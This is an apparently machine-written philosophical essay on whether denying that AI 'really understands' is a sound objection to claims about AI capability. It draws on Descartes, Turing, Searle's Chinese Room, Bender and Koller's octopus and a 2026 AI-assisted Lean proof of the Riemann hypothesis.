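# Is "It Doesn't Really Understand" a Sound Objection to Claims About What AI Can Do?

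## What is being denied when someone says a machine is not really intelligent?

When someone reports that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do something difficult, a common reply is that the system isn't really intelligent or doesn't really understand what it is doing. In a typical exchange in 2026, one person says, "This model can do research mathematics," and another replies, "It doesn't understand mathematics." The two speakers may disagree, but a person could accept both statements, because the first describes what the system does and the second describes what it is or what goes on inside it.

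A *capability claim* is a claim that a system can do a stated kind of task, under stated conditions, to a stated standard. Mathematics provides unusually clear examples. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, assisted by Anthropic's AI system Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof on four grounds. Experts had vetted the wording of the theorem, dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly that theorem, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. None of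 these grounds concerns the state of mind of the person or system that found the argument.

The mathematician Kit Yates (2026) concluded in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that AI had "overtaken humans in arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". That claim is too loose to test. A tighter version would be that a mathematician working with Claude can obtain a machine-checked proof of a conjecture that no one had been able to prove for more than 160 years. Anyone who quotes the result should mention the human partner and the proof checker, because they are among the conditions under which it was obtained.

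A *denial* is the statement that a system lacks real intelligence, understanding or some other property that people think distinctive of humans. The astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) made one in October, in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, after OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results found by its systems. Frank called the work "without a doubt an achievement, full stop", but objected that "dumping a proof of an old conjecture is very different from understanding" what the conjecture was about. These two claims are consistent. Frank also predicts that such systems will do much less for the rest of science because, he says, they lack the understanding that comes from living in the physical and social world. That prediction goes further than the denial and needs an additional argument.

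Frank supports the denial with an open letter in which leading mathematicians describe problem-solving as a mere tool for reaching conceptual understanding. But those mathematicians are worried about their own understanding, not the machine's. De Toffoli and Duede make the same complaint at length in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof ought to be something people can grasp, share and learn from, and that 17 million lines of code are not. Someone who agrees with them could believe that Claude understands the Riemann hypothesis perfectly and still think that mathematics has gained little. Their view is about what proofs are for, so it is not a denial in the sense used here.

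People have long accepted that a machine can do a task while denying that it understands the task. Hardly anyone thinks that a pocket calculator understands arithmetic, but hardly anyone checks its answers by hand because it doesn't. The philosopher Tim Maudlin gave an extreme example in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a February 2026 page about a *Nature* commentary arguing that present systems are already generally intelligent. He imagines a gigantic look-up table that pairs every possible typed input with a good reply. In principle it could handle any task that runs through a keyboard, yet "no one would say such a system is in the least intelligent". His objection works only if the table really does the tasks, so he grants the capability when he denies that the table is intelligent.

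People still deny in 2026 that machines are really intelligent. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) argue against the belief that these models differ too much from humans for any human attribute to fit them, but they describe it as prevalent among researchers. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) quotes policies of the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, current in April, which state that such systems "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking".

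The systems in dispute are mostly *large language models* (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers through which a computer passes its input. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or fragments of words; in Keller and Eisenmann's example, "unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". Developers first train the network on a huge amount of text, adjusting the numbers to make it better at predicting the next token. They then train it further on examples of instructions followed properly and on human raters' judgements of its answers. More recently they have added training on problems whose answers a program can check, chiefly in mathematics and programming. In this training, the network writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct results. As Lin points out, the later stages change the same numbers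 that hold the network's knowledge, and the product people use also adds search, tools and stored memory to the network.

"LLM" may mean a bare network or a whole product. Denials are usually about the entire class ("LLMs don't understand language"), whereas a careful capability claim is about one product doing one kind of task. The two speakers can therefore also be talking about different things.

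### Four senses of "understand"

Much of the trouble comes from the verb "understand." *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review by psychologists, a philosopher and a computer scientist, sorts existing accounts of understanding into those based on a system's performance, its internal model of the subject, its causal history with the subject, or its experience. It treats performance and internal models as the two core accounts, which can be combined, and history and experience as requirements that can be added to either.

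Their running example is a pair of toy programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a list of real measurements for particular times, such as one second and two seconds. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. But LOOK-UP gives no answer for a time that isn't on its list, such as two and a half seconds, while EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres. Someone who goes by the test score will still say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better.

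**Reliable performance on new cases** is the sense in which EQUATION does better here, despite its lower mark. It is also the only sense in which a denial directly contradicts a capability claim. "It doesn't understand mathematics" then means that the model will fail on problems unlike those in its training, which anyone can test by giving it such problems. But test results can mislead. Chen and colleagues note that even the best systems can adapt too closely to well-known benchmarks and do worse when the questions change slightly, and that a poor result can hide an ability that other conditions would bring out.

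Other people think that to understand something is to have **an internal model** of it. For them, EQUATION understood more than LOOK-UP from the start, because it contains the relation between time and distance, while LOOK-UP contains only instances of it. On this view, a test score is only evidence of understanding. Freeborn (2026) states the view precisely in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. A system understands a property of its subject when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is tied to the subject by stable principles, and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks that present neural networks often meet these conditions, though in a "fractured" way that falls short of the scientific ideal, because what they have learned doesn't line up with the symbols a scientist would use, doesn't explicitly reduce the complicated to the simple,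 and unifies its subject only weakly.

A system can perform well even when its internal model is wrong. Chen and colleagues cite a network trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, although the street map implicit in its predictions contained impossible streets. Someone who denies that this network understands the city is making a claim about its mechanism, which researchers can investigate. That claim gives some reason to expect errors on unusual journeys, but it doesn't show that the ordinary predictions were bad. A system could also have an accurate internal model and perform badly. If a person's brain turned out to encode Newton's law of gravitation, but the person misapplied it every time, few people would say that person understood it.

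**Grounding** is the connection that makes a word or an internal state be about something in the world. Suppose an image classifier answers "class 949". The number is arbitrary, but the answer is about strawberries because the training pictures with that label showed strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries. People disagree about whether an LLM's words are grounded. Some hold that the model inherits grounding from the people who wrote its training text, much as a schoolchild can refer to Napoleon through a long chain of earlier speakers. Others hold that grounding requires senses and movement, or an intention to communicate.

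Performance may not be able to settle this. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has come to know a patient called Alex. They also imagine a second Alex, whom the program has never met but who is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Its advice would presumably suit either of them. Someone who still says that it understands only the Alex it has met is making a judgement about the program's history, which doesn't depend on the quality of its advice.

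**Conscious experience** is the most demanding sense. In an example Chen and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Stephen Turner, a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. She means that the girl hasn't experienced love, even if she can use the word correctly. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding in general requires conscious experience. Some think that consciously imagining a thing yields a deeper grasp of it. For example, picturing a bowling ball beside a peppercorn helps most people grasp the Sun's size relative to the Earth better than the bare figure of 1,300,000 does. But there is no widely accepted theory of experience and no accepted way to measure it, so there is currently very little evidence against which to test a denial in this sense.

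EQUATION shows how a system could perform reliably and lack experience. For any number of seconds, including one that nobody has ever timed, it returns the right distance for a fall in a vacuum. It is one line of arithmetic, and it would be odd to suppose that it feels anything. Its subject may be too small to deserve the word "understanding", but a larger subject requires more and better machinery of the same general sort, and it isn't obvious at what point experience would become necessary. *Artificial Persons* (2026) summarises the view of Simonelli, who defends the general thesis with an inferentialist account, which ties the grasp of a concept to the inferences one can draw with it. This account would allow a system to understand concepts without being sentient.

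*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) contrasts two eminent AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton believes that LLMs understand language, while Yann LeCun has declared that current systems don't understand the world and aren't as smart as a household cat. According to Nguyen, such disagreements owe less to the evidence than to unstated assumptions about what understanding requires, and Hinton doesn't appear to offer a definition. This seems right about much of the debate, though perhaps too forgiving. Part of LeCun's complaint is that the systems plan and reason badly, which is a claim about performance that tests can refute.

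### Gold, fool's gold and functionalism

Some denials that a machine is intelligent are based on the kind of thing it is, so no result about its performance could refute them. Fool's gold, or iron pyrite, is yellow and glitters like gold, but it is a compound of iron and sulphur, whereas gold is the element whose atoms have 79 protons. The philosopher Saul Kripke used this example in lectures in 1970 to argue that a substance's inner constitution makes it what it is, while its familiar appearance only helps people identify it. *Essentialism* is the thesis that things have natures of this sort, which determine what they are and can be. An *essentialist argument* about AI is an argument that a machine cannot have some property, such as understanding, because of the kind of thing it is, no matter what it does.

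The comparison with pyrite supports the denial less than it might seem to. Pyrite has about a quarter of gold's density and shatters under a hammer, whereas gold flattens, so simple tests reveal the hidden difference. If understanding resembled gold in this respect, a machine without it should eventually fail some test, and it would make sense to look for that test. Chemists also know that what makes an atom gold is its 79 protons. Nobody has found an equivalent for intelligence, so an essentialist about minds needs to say what the essential property is (being alive, say, or having nerve cells) and give a reason to think it is essential.

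Maudlin argues that good answers are strong evidence of intelligence in a human being, who presumably produces them much as other humans do, but weaker evidence in a machine that engineers built. Similarly, a shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but a glance is no longer enough once the shopper learns that manufacturers make convincing imitations. A silicon-based alien would get more credit than a computer, because it would presumably have evolved. Origin matters to Maudlin as a clue to how the answers are produced, while the material doesn't matter in itself. Better knowledge of that process could in principle change the verdict.

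Psychologists use the word "essentialism" for something else, a habit of thinking as if things had hidden natures, whether or not they do. In the 1980s Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that doctors had altered to look like a skunk, and the older children insisted that it was still a raccoon. They were right, so the habit doesn't show that the philosophical thesis is false. But people reason in the same way about nationalities and castes, which have no inner constitution. Since the habit produces conviction without an argument, a strong feeling that a machine couldn't *really* understand is poor evidence that it couldn't, and the thesis still needs to be argued for.

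The main rival to essentialism about the mind is *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. A mousetrap can be made of wood and wire or of plastic, so long as it catches mice. Likewise, on this view, the belief that it is raining is whatever state typically results from seeing rain and leads someone who wants to stay dry to pick up an umbrella. Nerve cells can implement such a state, and perhaps silicon can too.

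Functionalists don't have to accept that everything that gives good answers has a mind. Nguyen distinguishes them from behaviourists, who judge by outward competence alone; a functionalist also asks how a system's internal states are organised and what they cause. LOOK-UP might match a physicist's answer for every time on its list, but nothing in the program plays the causal role that a grasp of gravity plays in the physicist. A functionalist could therefore agree with Maudlin that the look-up table does not understand.

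*Functional understanding* is understanding defined by what it enables, such as explaining, applying and transferring what one knows. Lin holds that LLMs have a substantial amount of it in bounded domains, where they generalise systematically and reason in several steps, but that they lack the embodied, experiential understanding of a human being. *Artificial Persons* also cites Beckmann and Queloz (2026), who argue from research on the inner workings of these networks that they do more than imitate linguistic patterns, and propose that understanding comes in tiers. If someone says that a model can do research mathematics but doesn't understand mathematics, a functionalist will ask which part of a mathematician's work the model can't do, or which internal process it lacks. An essentialist can reply that the model need not lack either, and still deny that it understands.

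## Does a lack of real understanding limit what a machine can do?

To get from his denial that AI understands the world to his forecast that it will do much less for the rest of science, Frank needs a premise that connects the missing property with the task. With E for whatever the machine allegedly lacks and T for the task, the full argument runs:

1. The system lacks E.
2. Nothing can do T without E.
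3. So the system cannot do T.

Anyone who accepts the first two lines has to accept the third. But the first line, the denial, doesn't mention T, and the pocket calculator shows that a machine can do a task without understanding it. Only the second line, the *necessity premise*, links understanding to T, and people tend to leave it unstated, as in "It doesn't understand maths, so it can't do research."

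When nobody states the premise that a task requires understanding, the meaning of "understand" can easily change partway through the argument. Many people find it obvious that a language model has no conscious experience of mathematics. Many also find it obvious that nobody could do mathematical research without understanding mathematics, in the sense of being able to apply its ideas to new cases. Both beliefs may be right, but they don't show that the model can't do mathematical research, because "understanding" means an experience in one premise and an ability in the other. If it means the ability in both, the argument is valid, but then saying that the model doesn't understand is already a claim about what it can do.

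The usual support for a necessity premise is that people rely on E when they do T, but this is weak because a machine may do T some other way. In *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*, Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022) reject the necessity premise. They argue that a computer can solve a problem by following a sequence of steps inferred from data, whether or not it grasps what the data or the task means. Since those steps already explain everything the machine does, Garrido-Merchán and Blanco see no need to attribute understanding to present systems.

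Where E is consciousness, Flanagan and Polger (1995) reject the necessity premise outright. They defend what they call conscious inessentialism, the view that any intelligent activity, in any domain, could in principle go on without the conscious experience that accompanies it in us. They deny only that consciousness is logically or metaphysically necessary, so someone could agree with them and still think that no machine anyone is likely to build will do T without E, or that systems without E usually do T badly. Those weaker premises are enough for a practical forecast, but they support only the conclusion that a machine without E probably won't do T, not that it cannot.

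### Does the missing property make a difference?

Suppose a system without E would fail at T. Then a system that succeeds at T is evidence against the argument, because either the system has E after all or T doesn't require it. The success doesn't show which, so an essentialist who is certain that no machine has E can keep that belief by giving up the premise that T requires E. But the argument against the capability claim needs both premises, so it fails whichever one is given up.

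If E makes no difference to T, the denial may still be true and may matter a great deal for other reasons, but it is no objection to the claim that the system can do T. For instance, once the checkers had accepted the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, "Claude doesn't understand it" was no longer a reason to doubt that the theorem is true.

This dilemma works only if the system has really succeeded at T. LOOK-UP scores well on the times in its list, but describing T as "predicting how far things fall" would overstate what it has done. A critic who says that LOOK-UP doesn't understand gravity may be making this point, in which case the remedy is to restate T. Failing at T also doesn't show that a system lacks E, since a person who understands chess can still lose a game.

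### Descartes's two tests

René Descartes thought that a machine's lack of understanding would show in what it did. In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), he described the bodies of animals as machines and held that nobody could tell a real ape from a mechanical one with the same organs and outward form. But he thought people could distinguish machines in human form from real humans in two ways. Such machines might utter words, and even cry out when someone touched them in a certain place, but they would never arrange their words to answer whatever people said in their presence, as the dullest human being can. And although they might do many things as well as any of us or better, they would fail at others, which would reveal that they acted without knowledge, "solely from the disposition of their organs".

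Descartes was a thorough essentialist who believed that the rational soul could not arise from matter and that God had to create it separately. Unlike most people who deny that machines understand, he also gave a reason for the necessity premise. He wrote that reason is "an universal instrument" that serves on every occasion, whereas a mechanical organ needs a particular arrangement for each action. He argued that life presents so many different occasions that it is "morally impossible" for one machine to contain enough arrangements. In his time, that phrase meant too improbable to matter in practice. His version of the premise is therefore a claim about practical necessity, supported by something like a counting argument.

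Descartes did not count success at a single task as evidence of reason. A clock made of wheels and weights keeps time better than we do, and some animals surpass us at particular things but show no skill at others, which he took as a sign that they have no reason at all. A machine with broad abilities would have counted against him. Machines now reply aptly to remarks nobody foresaw, so a follower of Descartes has to say either that they have reason or that apt conversation doesn't require it. Descartes deserves some credit for taking a position that evidence could challenge.

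The counting argument is weak because it assumes that every action needs its own arrangement. EQUATION's single formula gives answers for infinitely many times that nobody has listed. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, makes a more general point. Given the right program, a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states by definite steps, so one piece of hardware can replace an unlimited number of special devices. Descartes's problem then applies to programs instead of organs, and we would still have to show that some program can cope with "all the occurrences of life". Turing also says that the complaint about machines' lack of diversity is just a way of saying that they can't have much storage. That seems too quick, because more storage would lengthen LOOK-UP's list but still wouldn't let the program answer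 for a time that wasn't on it.

### Turing's replies

Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and wanted to replace it with a question about performance in the imitation game. In the version that became the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is the machine. Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, argues that Turing probably had Descartes's conversation test in mind. He also argues that both men took passing their tests to be a nearly certain sign of an inner cause of thinking, though they disagreed about what that cause was.

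People still disagree about what success in the game would show. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* lists three answers: that there is nothing more to thinking than such behaviour, that success is evidence that the machine imitates or duplicates the relevant features of a thinker's brain, and that a machine thinks if we react to it in the game as if it thinks. On all three answers the machine has held the conversation, so Turing's replies to his critics are useful here even to a reader who doubts that the game is a good test of thought.

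Turing's first relevant opponent was Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor who had argued in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. Turing answers that this standard, taken to the extreme, makes it impossible to know that anyone else thinks, since only by being that person could you be sure. Instead of arguing about it forever, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagines an oral examination of the machine. The examiner asks whether "a winter's day" could replace "a summer's day" in the opening line of its sonnet, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's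 day rather than a special one.

If this argument is meant to show that the machine thinks, it is open to Maudlin's objection that good answers are weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person. Turing needs less than this to defend the claim about what the machine can do, because Jefferson's complaint is about what caused the sonnet, and he would make the same complaint about a good one. Turing adds that he sees a real mystery about consciousness but doesn't think anyone has to solve it before answering the question about the game.

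A second group of objections takes the form "you will never be able to make one to do X". Turing lists examples of X from his critics, including having a sense of humour, learning from experience, using words properly, falling in love, and enjoying strawberries and cream. He thinks people make these objections because they have seen thousands of machines, all built for some narrow purpose, and have concluded that machines are narrow by nature. He compares this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

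The list mixes tasks with experiences. We can test whether a machine learns from experience, so a prediction that none will can turn out wrong. Enjoying strawberries is an experience, and lacking it doesn't obviously stop a machine from doing anything. Turing does allow that it might matter indirectly, because not sharing such pleasures could make it harder for a person and a machine to be friends in the way two people are. This claim that a task requires an experience is narrow and fairly plausible, since shared enjoyment is part of the point of such a friendship.

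Another supposed disability is that machines cannot make mistakes, so an interrogator could identify one by setting it a few sums. Turing replies that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. In one of his sample exchanges, the answer to 34,957 plus 70,764 comes after a 30-second pause and is 100 too low. He also suspects that many objections of this kind are the argument from consciousness in disguise. When someone describes a method by which a machine could do X, the critic is seldom impressed, because the method must be mechanical and so seems "rather base". The critic is then objecting to the method rather than disputing that a machine could do X.

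The same shift occurs in Turing's discussion of Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, "has no pretensions to originate anything". Turing thinks the evidence available to Lovelace gave her no reason to believe that it could, but this doesn't show that no machine could. A later version of the objection is that machines never take us by surprise. Turing reports that they often surprise him, and thinks that people who doubt this are assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. But he expects the critic to respond that the surprise comes from a creative act in his own mind, so the machine deserves no credit for it. He observes that this leads back to consciousness. By this point the critic no longer denies that machines surprise us, only that they deserve credit for it.

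Lovelace's objection also has a version that does bear on capability. Abramson describes a former composer who writes a program that reproduces her own earlier symphonies. Nobody would say that the computer had originated them, and Abramson argues that Turing would have agreed, because he thought that a thinking machine must be unpredictable even to someone who has its program. The objection doesn't refute the claim that this program can produce a symphony, but the origin of the music does show that it can't compose new symphonies on request, which listeners will discover once it has reproduced all of hers.

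### Objections about behaviour and objections about inner life

Chalmers (2010) addresses these objections in *The Singularity* while arguing that machines will eventually become far more intelligent than people. One of his arguments is that the brain is a machine, that we will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, and that doing so would give us AI. He sorts the opponents of this argument by what they deny.

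J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argue, in different ways, that no computer could match what human minds do. Lucas appeals to Gödel's theorem, according to which any consistent and sufficiently powerful formal system can neither prove nor disprove some statements. If he is right, people can do something that computers can't, so he is objecting to a claim about capability. Turing's short answer to such arguments was that people assert, without proof, that no such limits apply to the human intellect. Chalmers replies that an artificial system need not be a classical computer. Penrose thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, and Dreyfus thinks that it doesn't work by following symbolic rules. But both allow that the brain may be a mechanical system of some kind, in which case engineers might build another. Chalmers says that Dreyfus leaves open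 alternatives including connectionist processes, the family to which today's neural networks belong.

John Searle and Ned Block argue that a system could reproduce our behaviour and still lack a mind or intelligence. Searle explicitly grants that a program could behave exactly as if it understood. Chalmers believes they are wrong, but for his purposes he defines "intelligence" in terms of behaviour and dispositions to behave. He says that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world "whether or not these systems are truly conscious or intelligent".

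Chalmers's conclusion is about what machines will do, so his stipulation only sets aside a question he doesn't need to answer. He would be winning by definition if he were concluding that machines will have minds. Searle can accept the whole argument when it is understood as a claim about behaviour. But Chalmers can't use the stipulation to answer someone who says that the impressive outputs would never appear without consciousness, because that person, like Lucas, is making a claim about behaviour too.

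### What test scores can tell apart

Test results can help us choose between two explanations of a model's success only if the explanations lead us to expect different results. Suppose a model solves 95% of problems that resemble its training material (the figures here are invented). It may use a shallow method, relying on cues that happen to work for familiar problems, and would solve only 20% of new ones. Or it may use a general method and would solve 90% of new ones. Testing it on more familiar problems won't help us decide, because we would expect 95% either way.

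Someone sets ten new problems, and the model solves eight. If its method is general, the probability of any particular sequence of eight successes and two failures is 0.9⁸ × 0.1², or about 0.0043. If its method is shallow, the probability is 0.2⁸ × 0.8², or about 0.0000016. The result is therefore roughly 2,600 times as probable if the method is general. Under Bayes' rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, we should multiply our earlier odds by that ratio. Someone who began 100 to 1 in favour of the shallow method should end up about 26 to 1 in favour of the general one. Five successes in ten would instead have favoured the shallow method by about 18 to 1.

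The calculation assumes that the problems are new to the model and that one result doesn't affect another. If the answers had leaked into the training data, a shallow method would also have produced a high score, and the ratio of 2,600 would be invalid.

Suppose the general method covers two cases, one with E and one without, where E makes no difference to the answers. An essentialist may say that real understanding is like E in this respect. Suppose also that an observer starts out almost certain that the method is shallow, and gives each of the two general cases a probability of 1%.

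| Explanation | Expected score, familiar problems | Expected score, new problems | Probability before the test | Probability after 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow method, no E | 95% | 20% | 98% | 2% |
| General method without E | 95% | 90% | 1% | 49% |
| General method with E | 95% | 90% | 1% | 49% |

The test raised the probability that the model has E from 1% to 49% by nearly eliminating an explanation on which E was certainly absent. But the odds between "general with E" and "general without E" were even before the test and are still even, so a thousand more successes wouldn't take the probability of E above 50%. An observer who started out thinking that, given a general method, E was ten times less likely than its absence would still think so after any number of successes.

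*The Mimicry Trap*, by the neurobiologist Gilestro, makes this point by calling such an E "non-identifiable", meaning that the data are equally probable with it and without it. These data include what researchers find inside the system as well as what it does, so the argument doesn't apply to a denial about mechanism. If E is an accurate internal model, looking inside may change how probable E is even when the scores can't.

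Gilestro then applies Ockham's razor, the principle that we shouldn't assume more things exist than we need to. Nobody sees electrons or genes directly either, but they have consequences beyond what scientists introduced them to explain. An E without such consequences resembles phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off, and Gilestro thinks we should drop it. This further step is more debatable, because a person may believe in conscious experience because they have it, not as a hypothesis to explain test scores. Gilestro expressly leaves consciousness out of the argument. Whether or not we drop E, an observer who believes in "general without E" and one who believes in "general with E" should both expect 90% on the next set of new problems, so they don't disagree about what the model can do.

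### Conditions that nobody has tested

Someone who makes a denial can answer that E does affect performance, but only under conditions that nobody has tried. The network trained on taxi routes, whose implicit map contains impossible streets, illustrates this. Suppose a network with an accurate map would handle 90% of journeys with closed roads, and one with a faulty map only 40%. Someone who is 80% sure that the map is faulty should then expect a score of about 50%. The denial ("it doesn't really know the city") has lowered the forecast from 90% to 50% before anyone has closed a road, and anyone planning to use the network on such journeys would be wise to take it into account.

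The dilemma doesn't refute this reply, because the person giving it accepts that E makes a difference and says where. A denial can therefore be reasonable evidence about what a system will do. Its strength depends on two things that people often confuse: how likely the system is to lack E, and how well E predicts performance under the new conditions. The predictive link is easy to defend in the taxi case, since a faulty map gives a specific reason to expect trouble when the usual road is shut. It is harder to defend when the only support is that people who understand a subject cope better with novelty than people who have memorised it. That is true of people, but Turing's example of the English children shows the risk of extending such patterns to cases unlike those already seen.

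Short tests leave the most room for this kind of doubt. Daniel Dennett called the idea that success in a Turing test implies success at an indefinite number of other tasks the "quick-probe assumption". According to Abramson, Dennett concluded that the assumption fails only if someone improperly restricts the test. But actual tests are restricted. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) borrows Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". An ordinary user having a casual exchange may notice nothing amiss, while an expert looking for weaknesses may find one. The claim that a system doesn't really understand can be a fair reason to expect it to fail the expert's examination after passing the casual exchange, but it can't show that the system failed the casual exchange.

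Once someone has run the test, its result should replace the forecast. If the taxi network handles nine detours out of ten, it can handle detours of that kind, and its critics have to conclude either that its map was better than they thought or that a faulty map matters less than they thought. They may still expect it to fail under other conditions, such as in a city with new one-way streets, and that is a fair position because no one can test every condition. But each time the network succeeds where its lack of E was supposed to make it fail, the link between E and performance becomes less credible, and so does the next forecast based on it.

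Gilestro proposes a way to stop sceptics from predicting a new failure each time AI overcomes the last one. He would ask them at what point, if these systems kept improving as they have for the past five years, they would concede that the performance is no longer mimicry. The answer must be a test that someone could run and that would also count as evidence of intelligence in a human or an animal, and the sceptic must choose it beforehand and promise to accept the result. The comparison with humans and animals seems unnecessary in a dispute about capability. A hospital, for example, may reasonably demand a lower error rate from an unsupervised machine than from a doctor, so long as it states the standard. The commitment beforehand is harder to do without. Frank could make one by naming a piece of scientific work outside mathematics, the help the system may have, and a date by which he expects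 it still to fail.

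## Which arguments say that no program could understand?

The best-known argument that computers don't understand comes from the philosopher John Searle. He begins by supposing that the computer passes the test, so events couldn't prove his argument wrong in the way they could Frank's forecast about science.

### Searle's Chinese Room

Searle wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) in response to work by Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose software answered questions about short stories set in restaurants. In one such story, a man is served a badly burned hamburger and storms out without paying. A reader asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't mention it, and Schank's program could give the same sort of answer. Some people concluded that the computer literally understood the story, a view Searle called "strong AI". He had no objection to "weak AI", the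 view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and can recognise the characters only by their shapes. The rules tell him which shapes to hand back in response to the ones he receives. To the people outside, one batch is a story, another contains questions, and the shapes he hands back are answers, but he doesn't know this. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese even after the programmers become so good at writing rules, and he so good at following them, that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

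The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The argument depends on its second line, which Searle later backed with a general principle. Programs are purely syntactic, meaning they operate on symbols according to their form, while minds have semantics, meaning their states are about something. Searle holds that syntax alone is never enough for semantics.

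According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of what runs the program, and the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do every step in his head and leave the room. Everything in the system would then be in him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. He adds that if the right input, program and output were enough for understanding, we would have to say his stomach understands, since at some level of description it processes information too.

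Having Searle memorise the program doesn't settle whether anyone understands Chinese. The philosopher David Cole suggests asking him, in Chinese, how tall he is or what he had for breakfast. The answers won't be Searle's, because his own memories and beliefs play no part in producing them. If he ran a second program for Korean, the Korean answers might express quite different memories and include a denial of knowing any Chinese. So if anyone in there understands Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, and his not understanding it is poor evidence that nobody does. But Cole's point doesn't show that someone does, and to that extent Searle is right to complain that supporters of the systems reply simply insist that the system understands.

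In the robot reply, the program gets a body, with a camera to see and arms to act, so that its symbols have some connection with real hamburgers. Searle observes that anyone who says this has conceded that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a little man in the robot's head is the wrong sort of link to the world, and that another sort might still work.

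Searle gives a similar answer to people who propose simulating every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. He says a man could run the same simulation by opening and closing valves in an enormous set of water pipes, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Zenon Pylyshyn applied Searle's view to a case in which surgeons replace your brain cells one by one with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. You would probably keep speaking exactly as you do now, but eventually you would stop meaning anything by it. Searle's view therefore implies that a person could lose all understanding without making any more mistakes than before, and people who find that absurd have a reason to reject the view.

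The Chinese Room implies nothing about what machines can do, because Searle grants from the outset that any proposed program performs as claimed. He even agrees that we would find it irresistible to credit a sufficiently humanlike robot with a mind until we learned how it worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a difficulty with this position. If two creatures behave identically and only one understands, natural selection could never have favoured the one that does, because no predator, mate or fellow tribe member could have told them apart.

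*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) notes that anyone testing the room could ask, in Chinese, for the sum of any two numbers. There are infinitely many such questions, so the rulebook can't be just a list of stored answers like the one in LOOK-UP. It must include a method for adding. Searle can accept this, since his argument is meant to cover every program. But readers who imagine him leafing through a phrase book are imagining a room that would fail the test, and some of the argument's appeal may come from that picture.

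### The octopus and the bear

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding, distinguishes form from meaning. It defines form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. Under these definitions, to understand an expression is to work out what the speaker intends to communicate with it.

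Intents concern things outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system that learns only by predicting strings of text. They argue that no amount of text alone carries enough information to learn *M*. Stevan Harnad made a related point in 1990. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains his point by comparing a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary.

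Their story has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and poses as B. O handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's experiences with it, O replies, "Cool idea, great job!", and A may be satisfied, because she reads a meaning into the reply. But when a bear attacks and A grabs some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, O has nothing useful to offer.

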